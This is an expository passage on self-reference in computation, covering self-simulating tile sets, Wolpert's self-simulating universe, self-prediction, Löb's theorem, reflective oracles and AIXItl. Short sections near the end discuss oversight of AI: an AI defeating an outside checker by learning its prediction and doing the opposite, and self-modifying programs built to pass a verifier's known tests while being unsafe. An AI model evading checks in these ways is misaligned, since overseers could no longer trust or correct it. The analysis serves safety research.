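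To build such a tile set, Durand, Romashchenko and Shen first show how to simulate any given guest. Suppose each guest colour is a string of bits, and a program can check whether four colours make a permitted tile. The host's colours record each tile's coordinates within its block, which fixes where the blocks begin and end. A few tiles in the middle of each side of the block hold the bits of the guest's colour. Other tiles form wires that carry these bits to the *computation zone* at its centre.

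Each row of the computation zone shows the tape of a Turing machine at one moment, with time running upwards. Matching colours can ensure that each row follows correctly from the row below, because checking this only requires comparing small groups of neighbouring cells. The machine runs the program on the four colours that the wires bring in. The tiles fit together only if the machine accepts, so a block can exist only if its sides match a permitted guest tile.

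Durand and his coauthors use a universal machine and write the program along its tape in bits that never change, so a different guest doesn't need a different machine with its own colours. Most of the host's rules, such as those for coordinates, wires and the universal machine, are then the same for every guest.

For the guest to be the host itself, the program has to check the host's own rules. It can easily check the coordinates, the wires and the steps of the universal machine. Blocks then fit together into larger blocks with their own wires and computation zone. But nothing yet determines which program appears in that larger zone, and if it could be any program, the structure would be lost at the next level.

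One more rule fixes this. If a block stands for a tile in the row where the larger zone's program starts, it must carry the correct bit of the program. To check this, the program needs its own text, which is already on the machine's tape. The machine finds the right bit there and compares it with the bit in the block.

The check fits inside a block because each block checks only one tile. The block contains a program instead of a list of all the tiles, and the program's text grows only by the digits needed to write N. The number of steps in the check grows as a power of the number of digits in N, while the number of steps a block has room for grows in proportion to N. For example, if N is about a million, two coordinates take 40 bits, and a check that took 40³ steps would need only 64,000.

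The regress is not a problem either. Every tile belongs to a block, every block belongs to a larger block, and so on without end. The series starts with a single tile, and an infinite plane has room for all the blocks.

### Extra work at every level

For a large N, the check leaves most of the computation zone free for other things. In the simplest example, every tile carries one extra bit that its side colours don't show. Because the tile set simulates itself, blocks of every size also carry one extra bit each, and all these bits can be chosen independently. The average number of bits per tile stays finite because larger blocks are much rarer. If N is 1,000, the average is about 1.000001.

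The spare room also allows extra computation. A *substitution rule* replaces each letter in a grid with a square of letters. The Thue–Morse rule, for example, replaces 0 with a square whose rows are 01 and 10, and 1 with a square whose rows are 10 and 01. Durand and his coauthors make their tiles carry out any such rule. Each tile has its own letter and records the letter of its block. The program checks that tiles in the same block agree on the block's letter, and that each tile's own letter is the one the rule puts at its coordinates. It also checks that the letter in the block's computation zone matches the one its tiles record. N is usually much larger than the side length of the rule's squares, so the program applies the rule many times at once.

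The guest does this extra work too, because the instructions for checking letters are part of the program that every block must pass on to the next level. This proved case of self-simulation with further work contradicts the surplus argument, which implies that the guest would not do the extra work.

One result that depends on it concerns how far a tiling is from repeating. A non-repeating pattern could still nearly repeat, with only a few tiles out of place. Durand and his coauthors use the Thue–Morse rule to construct a tile set whose tilings are never close to repeating. If we shift any of these tilings by any whole number of tiles, then for any chosen fraction below a quarter, the shifted tiling differs from the original in more than that fraction of places in every large enough square. They bring the fraction that differs as close to 1 as they like by using larger blocks at each level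 and error-correcting codes.

Larger blocks also give a simple proof of Robert Berger's theorem that no program can tell, for every tile set, whether the tiles can cover the plane. Suppose that the blocks at each level also run some chosen program for as long as they have room, and that the tiles do not fit together if it halts. If the program never halts, a tiling exists. If it halts, even after a million steps, the blocks at some level are large enough to reach that point, so no tiling exists. A program that could always tell whether tiles can cover the plane could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. In this version, the tile set differs slightly at each level because the zoom factor changes, but the program text stays the same.

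### A universe that simulates itself

The *simulation hypothesis* is the idea that our universe is a simulation running on a computer. In most versions, the computer is in someone else's universe. David Wolpert asks whether it could be in our own, and whether we could be running the simulation ourselves. He circulated his paper in 2024 as *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, published it as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2025), and revised it again in January 2026.

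Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its *environment*, which is everything else. Time passes in steps, and the present state determines the next one. The environment has finitely many possible states, but the computer can always add more memory. The function g(Δt, w, n) gives the state of the universe at time Δt if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts in state n.

In Wolpert's definition, one universe (the host) simulates another (the guest) if, for any starting state of the guest and any time Δt, the host can start in a state from which its computer eventually halts with the guest's state at Δt in its memory. This is looser than the step-by-step condition for simulation, because each run has to produce the guest's state at only one moment, and the host can use a different program for each moment.

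He makes two assumptions about physics. The *physical Church–Turing thesis* is that a program can compute g. The *reverse physical Church–Turing thesis* is that the universe contains a computer that can run any program. A universe with such a computer can simulate any universe whose g is computable, because some program computes that g and the computer can run it.

This doesn't yet show that a universe can simulate itself. To do that, the program has to start from the state of its own computer, which contains the program. Wolpert solves this problem with the recursion theorem. He also assumes a stricter form of the reverse thesis, in which the computer starts with only a program and gets its data from the environment. For any fixed Δt, the theorem supplies a program e such that, for every w,

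e(w) = g(Δt, w, e).

The program e takes the state of the environment, adds its own text as the starting state of the computer, and computes the state of the whole universe at Δt. If the computer starts with e, its universe starts in the state that e used in its calculation, so e halts with a correct description of its own universe at Δt, including the computer.

The same program works for every starting state of the environment. But Δt is part of the program's text, so each Δt needs its own program. Another program can construct these.

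As with the program that ran itself for at most 1,000 steps, the host halts before its guest reaches the same point. The universe also does more than simulate itself, because life continues outside the computer, and the guest includes that life too.

Wolpert's definition also allows what he calls cheating, in which the computer does nothing until Δt and then copies the state of its environment. He excludes this by requiring the computer to be *shielded*, so that it has no contact with its environment after some early step. But a shielded computer could still record the environment's initial state, count to Δt, and only then work out what the environment had done in the meantime. Predicting its own state at Δt would be trivial, since it would only have been counting. Wolpert considers this a milder form of cheating.

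### Time inside the simulation

Because a self-simulation always finishes later than the moment it simulates, someone watching it unfold would see their own universe running slowly, although the people inside would notice nothing, because their clocks would slow down with everything else. (Wolpert also describes time in the guest as "sped up", but there he measures its speed by how many host steps the simulation takes.)

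The delay does not have to increase steadily. Each moment has its own program, so a later moment could take less time to compute than an earlier one. The computation only has to take longer than the stretch of time it covers.

Universes could also simulate each other in a loop. Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026) describes this consequence of Wolpert's work. If A simulates B and B simulates A, then A simulates itself through B. The delay applies to the whole loop, so at least one of the two simulations must take more steps than it covers. Otherwise A would have a complete description of its present state.

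Wolpert's proof does not establish his claim that self-simulation would produce an infinite regress of copies of you, each inside a computer that another copy is running. If every computer in the series simulates its universe step by step, each guest lags behind its host, as in the earlier example with nested guests, so a simulation that halts contains only finitely many copies.

### Could a real universe do this?

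Some critics argue that each simulation inside another must have less computing power than the one above it, so at some depth no further simulation is possible. Wolpert replies that self-simulation disproves the premise, because the host and the guest are the same universe. He is right that they can run the same programs. But each level runs more slowly when measured in the host's time, and his argument also depends on memory that can grow. In Popek and Goldberg's virtual machines, where memory is fixed, each level has less memory than the one above it.

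In a related objection, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that physical limits on information and energy would prevent a universe like ours from simulating a similar one. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* replies that his paper does not address the basic premise of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation hypothesis. Even if that reply succeeds, Vazza's objection still applies to self-simulation, where the host and the guest have the same physics. If his calculation is correct, we cannot simulate our whole universe in full detail.

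Wolpert proves that self-simulation is mathematically possible, but does not claim that we can do it. He uses "universe" to mean any suitable part of a universe, possibly described only roughly. A computer in a sealed room could satisfy his definition by simulating itself and a rough description of the room. A computer simulating everything around it is much less plausible, since its memory must hold the state of the whole environment as well as its own earlier state. In our universe, any extra memory must also be built from material in that environment.

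Wolpert points out that for any one Δt, the computer only has to run the program for that Δt, which halts and so uses a finite amount of memory. But that amount has no upper limit as Δt grows. He accepts that facts about the cosmos might prevent any computer in our universe from running every program, and suggests that approximate versions of his results might still apply.

Wolpert tries to make the assumptions more plausible with an example from Newtonian physics, in which point masses move through empty space under gravity. Each possible starting arrangement, chosen from an infinite grid, stands for a starting state of a universal machine, and the arrangements that follow stand for the machine's later states. The example has the same problem as the tally machine, because we have to run the universal machine ourselves to know what a later arrangement stands for. Wolpert also cites other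 Newtonian designs for computers, but notes that they typically require someone to set and read physical quantities with unlimited precision.

The assumption that g is computable may also be false. Wolpert writes that nobody has proposed an experiment where we would know the exact starting state of a closed system but could not, even in principle, compute a later measurement. *The Slowdown Theorem* challenges this by analysing a classical particle scattering off a sharp wedge. It argues more generally that some classical experiments have undecidable observables, meaning measurable quantities that no program can always compute. Wolpert mentions that some researchers respond to such examples by limiting the thesis to systems that people could build in a finite time. A perfectly sharp wedge might not qualify, since real wedges are made of atoms.

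Quantum mechanics raises another difficulty. Under the *no-cloning theorem*, no physical process can make a perfect copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. But the self-simulating computer has to take in the state of its environment while the environment continues to evolve from that state. Wolpert leaves open whether this makes self-simulation impossible at the quantum level.

### Which one is you?

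If a universe containing you simulated itself, the simulation would contain someone exactly like you. In the 2024 abstract, Wolpert called it meaningless to ask which one is "really us". In the 2026 abstract, he describes both as equally "real", but in the paper he still calls it meaningless to ask which is the real you and which is a copy, because no experiment could tell them apart. He contrasts this with a machine that copies a person and then lets the copy lead a separate life. In a self-simulation, the copy keeps doing exactly what the original does.

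Three things weaken this conclusion. First, the definition requires only a correct description of the universe at Δt. If the computer found that description by a shortcut that skipped the moments in between, it is unclear whether anyone inside the simulation would have lived through them. Wolpert mentions a stricter version that outputs a list of moments, but producing that list would not by itself mean that anyone lived through them.

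Second, people can sometimes tell that they are not inside a particular simulation. The simulation covers the time up to Δt and finishes after Δt. Nobody inside it gets that far, so a person who sees it finish must be outside it, though they could be inside another simulation. Until Δt, Wolpert's claim that a person inside the simulation and a person outside it cannot tell which they are still holds.

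Third, two things can be exactly alike (*qualitatively* identical) without being the same thing (*numerically* identical). Two laptops that count down from 3 have the same run, but breaking one does not break the other. The host and the guest are easier to tell apart than the laptops, because the guest depends on the host, but not vice versa. If you switch off the computer when the guest has reached only its first hour, the guest's life stops and yours continues. Before that moment, you might have had no way of knowing which of the two you were, but the answer would have mattered to you. Wolpert can call the question of which one you are meaningless only if he also claims that a difference nobody can detect from the inside is not real.

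Someone who agrees with Searle would object at an earlier step, by denying that the simulated person has experiences at all. Wolpert doesn't argue against this view. He makes no distinction between real universes and "only simulated" ones, so his proof cannot settle whether the same computation always makes the same person.

Self-simulation also makes it harder to estimate the probability that we are in a simulation. If we were simulating ourselves, we would be both the simulated people and the people running the simulation. Wolpert points out that we would have to decide how many instances of us to count before we could estimate that probability.

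He also argues that we can never be sure whether our universe simulates itself only until some future time, when the two versions of us would split. His argument uses *Rice's theorem*, by which no program can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. So no general method can determine which universes simulate themselves. But this doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular universe, just as the halting problem doesn't stop us from proving that the countdown halts.

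Finally, Wolpert considers an encrypted self-simulation. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, a computer can process encrypted data without decrypting it, and only someone with the key can easily read the result. If we ran a simulation of ourselves this way and lost the key, the simulation would still be accurate, and the people inside would notice nothing unusual. But its contents would look like noise to us, and we could not use it to decide anything.

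## Predicting one's own output before producing it

A program can simulate itself without predicting its output. The host that alternates between running its guest and testing numbers simulates its own run forever, but the guest always lags behind, so the simulation never provides information about a step the host has not yet taken. A program whose instructions are to store the number 5 as its prediction and then output 5 has a correct prediction before it produces the output, without simulating anything.

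The contrariness argument concerns a system that works out its answer before giving it, then gives the opposite answer. Logicians call this kind of reasoning a *diagonal argument*. It does prove something, but less than people often conclude from it.

### The program that does the opposite

Let a *predictor* be a program P that takes the text of any program and outputs 0 or 1 as its prediction. To keep things simple, suppose that the programs it predicts take no input and can output only 0 or 1. Suppose also that P halts on every text. By the recursion theorem, there is a program c with these instructions:

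1. Work out the full text of c.
2. Run P on that text.
3. If P outputs 1, output 0. If P outputs 0, output 1.

The program c outputs 1 − P(c), where P(c) is P's prediction of c's output, either 0 or 1. Since P always halts, c halts too, and P's prediction is wrong.

For example, a very bad predictor might output 1 for texts with an even number of characters and 0 for the rest. If the text of c has 240 characters, this predictor outputs 1, and c outputs 0. A far more sophisticated predictor fails in the same way, because c runs the predictor before answering and then outputs the opposite.

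The argument proves that for every predictor that always answers, there is a program it gets wrong, but not that there is one program every predictor gets wrong. We can find the output of c by running it. We could then build a new predictor P′ that gives the right answer for c and agrees with P otherwise. But P′ has a contrary program of its own, which consults P′ instead of P. Lucas and the defender of machines went through a similar series of moves, with a new formula for each new machine.

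A predictor can avoid mistakes by not answering. For example, an interpreter predicts a program's output by running the program. If a program c runs an interpreter on itself to predict its own output, the interpreter runs c, which runs the interpreter on c again, and so on. Neither ever halts, so the interpreter never makes a prediction about c. A predictor that has to halt could output "don't know" instead.

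The contrary program also has to be able to consult the predictor in time. If P takes a year to answer and c has to answer within a second, c cannot use this method. So the result is that no predictor that always answers is right about every program that can consult it.

### Four ways to respond to a prediction

Doing the opposite is only one way to use a prediction. A program that receives a prediction of 0 or 1 and then outputs 0 or 1 can follow any of four rules:

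| Rule | Output if the prediction is 0 | Output if the prediction is 1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always output 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reverse the prediction | 1 | 0 | none |

Only the last rule makes a correct prediction impossible. If a program copies the prediction, every predictor is right, even the one that counts characters. With more possible outputs, there are more ways to avoid a correct prediction. If we choose a program's response to each possible prediction at random, the chance that no prediction is correct is 25% with two possible outputs and about 35% with ten.

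This answers the contrariness argument. Its first premise is that *any* system of a certain kind can work out its own output before giving it, and the contrary system is a counterexample. But it doesn't follow that *no* system can do so, and systems that follow the other three rules can predict their own output correctly.

The argument is also consistent with the contrary system simulating itself, since the system can have its own text and run it. If it waits for the result, though, it never halts, so it never gets an answer to reverse. The chess program, by contrast, can safely give a different output from its simulation, because the simulation used a different input and is still correct.

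### Popper's machines and MacKay's brain

Philosophers discussed self-prediction before people on the mailing lists did. In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine that obeys classical physics and predicts physical events cannot predict all of its own future states. One reason was that a machine changes its state by recording it, so its information about itself is always a little out of date. Popper compared this with Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write down his life than to live it.

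This is closer to the storage argument than to the contrary program, because it depends on the machine having to describe all of itself. Popper took it as a reason to call even classical physics indeterministic. If we distinguish determinism from predictability, as Svozil does, it shows only that a machine cannot predict everything about itself from the inside. Each state could still determine the next.

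Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain and information theory, applied a similar idea to people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose your brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and an observer has worked out from its present state what you will choose. Your beliefs depend on the state of your brain, so if you came to believe the prediction, your brain would change and the observer's calculation would no longer describe it.

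The observer could look for a prediction that allows for this change and would be correct if you believed it. MacKay replied that such a prediction would be correct only if you believed it, so you would not be mistaken to reject it. He concluded that no complete prediction is one that you must believe, even if the observer can predict you perfectly without telling you the prediction.

MacKay's conclusion is right about a complete description of your brain, because that description has to include whether you believe it, but it does not always hold for a prediction of what you will choose. If you are going to order tea whatever anyone tells you, "you will order tea" is correct whether or not you believe it. This is possible because the prediction leaves out most of your brain, including the part that changes when you hear it.

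### A program that proves what it will output

A program can also find out its own output by proof. *Peano arithmetic* is a standard set of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. We can encode programs and their runs as numbers, so arithmetic can express sentences such as "this program outputs 1". A program can check whether a given string is a valid proof, and it can go through all strings in order of length. Consider a program, L, that does the following:

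1. Work out the full text of L.
2. Go through all possible proofs in Peano arithmetic.
3. On finding a proof that L outputs 1, output 1 and halt.

There is a proof that L outputs 1, so L finds it and halts with output 1. This is not obvious at first, because it also looks consistent for there to be no proof and for L to search forever.

This follows from *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S, where "provable" means provable in Peano arithmetic. Let S be the sentence "L outputs 1". Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S" with a proof that traces L's instructions. If a proof of S exists, the search reaches one after finitely many steps, and L then outputs 1. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so the search succeeds.

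Löb's theorem may look like a trick, but its proof is short. Assume that arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S".

1. By a method much like the one behind the recursion theorem, we can construct a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "if G is provable, then S".
2. Suppose G is provable. Then "if G is provable, then S" is provable as well. Arithmetic can also check the proof of G, so it proves "G is provable". Together these give a proof of S.
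3. So if G is provable, S is provable, and by the assumption it follows that S.
4. Step 3 has established "if G is provable, then S", which is equivalent to G. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so G is provable.
5. By step 2, S is provable.

L differs in an important way from a program that runs itself and returns its own answer, which never halts. Both programs copy a prediction about themselves, so any output would be consistent. But the second program has to carry out every step of its guest's run, while a proof can establish how a run ends without going through all its steps. Once L has found the proof, it knows its output before giving it. (Two programs can also use Löb's theorem to cooperate, by proving facts about each other.)

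If we replace 1 with 0 throughout the instructions, the program searches for a proof that it outputs 0, finds one, and outputs 0. The output of a program that copies its prediction can therefore depend on which output it tries to prove, and consistency alone doesn't make that output 1.

This method fails for a program that does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that it outputs 0 or that it outputs 1, and outputs the other number as soon as it finds one. If it found a proof that it outputs 1, it would output 0. Peano arithmetic could also prove that it outputs 0, by writing out the finite run, and would therefore be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the program searches forever.

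L halts in the mathematical sense, but its search would take too long for any real computer to finish. If the shortest proof had 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50, L might have to check about 50^1000 strings. A practical version would need a better way to search for proofs.

### Languages in which every program halts

So far, contrary programs and interpreters have avoided contradiction by running forever. That is impossible in a language whose programs all halt. This is why the simple language FOR cannot interpret itself, since an interpreter would allow a program whose answer is one more than itself. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, write such a program as follows, where u(f, x) is the interpreter's output when it runs f on x:

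p(x) = u(x, x) + 1.

When we give p its own text as input, we get p(p) = u(p, p) + 1 = p(p) + 1.

People took this to apply to every language whose programs all halt. *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) calls this belief the normalization barrier and presents a self-interpreter for one such language, System F-omega. In this small language, programs are functions, and every part of a program has a *type*, which specifies what kind of data it is or what kind it takes and returns. A type checker rejects any program whose parts do not fit together. Programs that pass always reach a *normal form*, a final result with nothing left to compute.

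Brown and Palsberg also used an unusual definition of a self-interpreter. Érdi (2015), in slides also called *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, explains the choice using an example language with numbers and strings. An *unquoter* turns the string "3 + 5" into the program 3 + 5, which the language then computes as usual to get 8. A *reducer* turns the string "3 + 5" into the string "8". Their self-interpreter is an unquoter.

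The representations of programs must also meet two conditions. Each representation must be in normal form, so that it is data rather than unfinished computation, and different programs must have different representations. Without the first condition, every program could represent itself, and the unquoter could return its input unchanged.

The standard proof breaks down at the step where p receives its own text. In the version with numbers, every program accepts any number, so p(p) makes sense. In F-omega, the type of a representation depends on the type of the program it represents. To repeat the proof, we would need a program that takes a representation x, recovers the program it represents, and applies that program to x. The type checker may reject this because, as Érdi points out, applying a program to its representation may have no type even if each has one.

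The failure of the impossibility proof left open whether an interpreter exists, so Brown and Palsberg also had to build one. Their simplest method of quoting a program, or turning it into data, puts an unknown function m in front of every function the program applies. For example, square(3) becomes m(square)(3), which the computer cannot evaluate while m is unknown. To unquote the expression, we replace m with the function that returns its input unchanged. That gives square(3) again, which evaluates to 9.

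This representation supports only unquoting. Brown and Palsberg's main construction also lets programs in F-omega measure the size of a represented program or test whether it is in normal form.

In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), Andrej Bauer argued that the definition of a self-interpreter is too easy to satisfy, because practically any language of this kind that can encode numbers and pairs has one. For instance, a program can be represented by its code number paired with its finished result. The code number makes each representation different, and the "interpreter" only has to return the result. Bauer admitted that he had abused the definition and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a good structure that his lacks, and he asked for a better definition. Dan Doel, one of his readers, suggested that people usually use "self-interpreter" to mean something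 closer to a reducer.

Ding and Zhang reconsidered the question for an interpreter that works more like those for real programming languages. It takes the text of a program as a number, checks the types itself, and outputs either a code for the program's normal form or an error. All texts now have the same type, so the type checker can no longer block a program from receiving its own text. They also assume a function that joins the text of a program to the text of its input. They then build a program whose normal form would have to contain a code for itself, with something wrapped around it. This is impossible if, as in ordinary numberings, the code for an expression is larger than any number written out inside it. So F-omega has no interpreter of this kind.

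The two results are consistent because they are about different things. In *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, Brown and Palsberg later distinguished recognizers, which recover a program from its representation, from evaluators, which compute its result. Their evaluator is for a language with recursive types, where programs can run forever.

It is less clear what is possible between these two cases. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown writes that nobody has yet produced a self-reducer for a language whose programs all reach a normal form. His own has "fuel", a limit on how much work it does, so it resembles the program that simulates itself for 1,000 steps. Verkleij, however, claims in a thesis on self-interpreters, *A study in meta*, that a self-evaluator for such a language is possible. The two claims may be about different kinds of program,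 since so much has depended on definitions so far.

To defeat a predictor, the contrary program must give it the program's own text and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A language that prevents this can include tools that would be contradictory in a less restrictive language, but those tools cannot do everything we might want from a predictor.

### Answering at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) lets the contrary program request a prediction of its own output, but changes the kind of answer it gets. The paper was motivated by games where each player tries to predict the other. In *Matching Pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have access to each other's text and can predict each other's choices. The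 first would choose whatever the second chose, and the second would choose the opposite of the first's choice. No pair of choices satisfies both conditions.

The players also cannot run each other, since each would wait forever for the other to finish. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is playing against them.

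An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer for itself. Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle. A program can ask it about any program M that is certain to output 0 or 1, including one that consults the same oracle. The question is whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than some number p. The oracle is *reflective* if its answers follow three rules:

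- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it can answer either way, and can choose at random.

Now let M be the contrary program. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would always answer yes and M would always output 0, making the probability 0. If it were less than one half, the oracle would always answer no and M would always output 1, making the probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. This is consistent because the oracle answers yes half the time and M outputs 1 the other half.

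M still does the opposite of what the oracle's answer suggests on every run. This no longer makes the oracle wrong, because the answer is about the probability that M outputs 1, which is one half. If M asked about a probability of 0.4 instead, it would output 1 exactly 40% of the time, and the oracle would answer yes 60% of the time.

Randomness helps because it lets the oracle answer "yes" with any probability between 0 and 1. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, a contrary program's probability of outputting 1 falls steadily from 1 to 0, so at some point in between, the oracle's answer is consistent with the program's behavior. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem, which generalizes this argument, to prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once.

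A program that copies a prediction of its own output can be consistent with several oracles. Suppose the program queries an oracle on whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The rules allow the oracle to always answer yes, always answer no, or choose its answer by tossing a fair coin.

With a reflective oracle, an agent can choose well without simulating itself. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and let the value of an outcome be the number of dollars divided by 20. The agent uses a test program that outputs 1 with probability

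(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. The same method works for other values, because the probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The values can even depend on other agents that use the oracle. In Matching Pennies, both players then choose heads half the time. In general, such agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

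No ordinary program can replace the oracle. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's chance of answering yes to within 0.1. A contrary program could run that calculation on the question about its own output, then output 0 if the result was above one half and 1 otherwise. It would toss no coins, so it would output 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the calculation would be wrong in both cases.

A program can still approach the right answers. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles that are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on the oracle's probabilities but cannot in general tell how close they are. They use these oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

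Fallenstein and colleagues also show that the problem is computable when a finite set of programs make a limited number of queries, all about each other. They turn it into a game with finitely many players, and any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of that game gives probabilities that satisfy the rules for those programs.

### The claim that no intelligence can model itself

In discussions of AI, people sometimes credit Wolpert with a theorem that no intelligence can model itself. They suppose that an agent has a perfect predictor of its own behaviour, then describe a situation in which the agent, or something around it, uses the prediction to bring about the opposite.

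The diagonal argument shows that an agent cannot predict all its own behaviour in every situation, if those situations include ones where something acts against the prediction. A program can still model itself in many other ways, such as having its own full text, repeating its own run with a delay, and knowing many of its outputs in advance. Wolpert's earlier theorem on prediction is about whether one computer can be right about every physical system, and his later work proves that a universe containing a computer could simulate itself.

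Outside checks on an AI may be a good idea, because its own account of what it will do could be mistaken or misleading. Some people argue for them from the theorem instead, concluding that an AI will always have behaviour it cannot foresee. The theorem is a poor reason, because it doesn't show that a particular AI will ever meet a situation that defeats its predictions. An outside checker also faces the same problem if the AI can find out what the checker predicts and do the opposite. Keeping the prediction secret from the AI removes this problem, wherever the predictor is.

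### Whether anyone can verify an AI that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a more formal argument about AI systems that rewrite their own programs. The paper represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions on the rule and on the definition of safety, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status as the present one. The proof applies Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for determining what programs compute, to this property.

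That result is correct as a claim about all programs. But it does not imply the paper's further claim that we can certify a system as permanently safe only if it eventually stops changing what it computes. A small example shows that this further claim is false.

In this example, a program is safe if it halts on every input and outputs an even number. When the system modifies itself, the new version first runs the old version on the input 0. If the result is 0, the new version outputs 1. Otherwise, it runs the old version on its own input and adds 2 to the answer. If the system starts as a program that outputs 2 on every input, the next version always outputs 4, the one after that always outputs 6, and so on. The result is never 0, so no version ever reaches the instruction to output 1. This proves that every version is safe and computes a function that no earlier version computed.

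The example meets the paper's conditions. The rule depends only on what the old version computes, and it turns a program that never halts into another that never halts, so both are unsafe. It also turns the safe program that always outputs 0 into an unsafe one that always outputs 1. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting program, whether the next version keeps its safety status. But we can still tell for the program that starts at 2. The paper's proof assumes that certifying one series of versions would answer the question for all programs, but it would answer it only for the programs in that series.

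Elsewhere in the paper, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle check any particular finite system (though this may take impractically long), but that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the results don't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

Another theorem in the paper concerns a verifier that, at each stage, tests a system on a finite set of inputs and approves it if it behaves correctly on all of them. If we know which inputs the verifier will use, we can design a series of programs that behave correctly on those inputs and incorrectly on the rest. The verifier will approve every version, even though they are all unsafe. This is a limit on testing, but it does not apply to a verifier that also reads the program's text, which might easily show that the program treats untested inputs differently.

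The paper calls this a diagonal argument in the tradition of Cantor and Turing. But the argument's construction is almost the same as one the paper earlier describes as "requiring no diagonalisation". It works as long as the tests leave some inputs out, without any program having to consult a prediction about itself.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor good enough to check a general AI must itself be a general AI that can change itself, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. But checking a proof requires much less ability than finding one. A small program that never changes can check a proof about a much more capable system, just as a short argument by induction covers every version in the even-number example. Gumbau Mezquita considers requiring an AI to supply a proof before it acts, but objects that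 this would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, and how serious it is depends on how often someone can find proofs for a useful system's actions.

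## The 2003 dispute: can a bounded agent model its own copy?

An agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself has to predict a program with the same text as its own. In 2003, members of the AGI list, a mailing list on artificial general intelligence, argued about whether AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, could do this well enough to cooperate with its copy. Marcus Hutter designed AIXItl to do at least as well as any program within certain limits of length and time, so its failure at a simple game would be a serious objection.

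### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) treats an agent and its environment as two programs that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions.

AIXI starts without knowing which program its environment is, so it takes account of every program that fits the history so far. A program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q). A program that is three bits shorter than another therefore has eight times its weight. The value of a policy p is

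V(p) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(p, q),

where the sum covers all these environment programs, and R(p, q) is the total future reward that p would collect from q. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that it is not even limit-computable, so no program can produce estimates that are sure to converge on its choices. The environments in AIXI's sum are all programs, so they cannot contain an exact copy of AIXI, but they can contain one of AIXItl, which is a program.

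### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXItl uses only policies that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per cycle. It cannot calculate their values, so each policy has to output an estimate of its own future reward, called its *claim*, along with its action. A policy whose claim was always a billion would win every comparison, so Hutter admits a policy only if there is a proof, of limited length, that its claim never exceeds its value V, whatever the history.

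AIXItl works as follows:

1. Go through every string of the permitted proof length, and keep each policy for which one of these strings is a valid proof.
2. Discard the policies that are longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining policy on the history for at most t steps. If it doesn't finish, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action of the policy with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

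Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, or about a billion with l = 20 and t = 1,000. AIXItl checks the proofs only once, but this takes far longer. For proofs of 100 bits, it would take about 10^34 steps.

A message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page of mailing-list excerpts on Hutter's website, describes AIXItl as evaluating every program of a certain length, then running the best one. This omits that AIXItl chooses again in every cycle, and that it chooses by what policies can prove about themselves. Hutter proves that no policy within the limits that has a short enough proof ever makes a higher claim than AIXItl. He points out that a policy might act well but be unable to justify a high claim in time. AIXItl would then choose a worse policy with a better proof instead.

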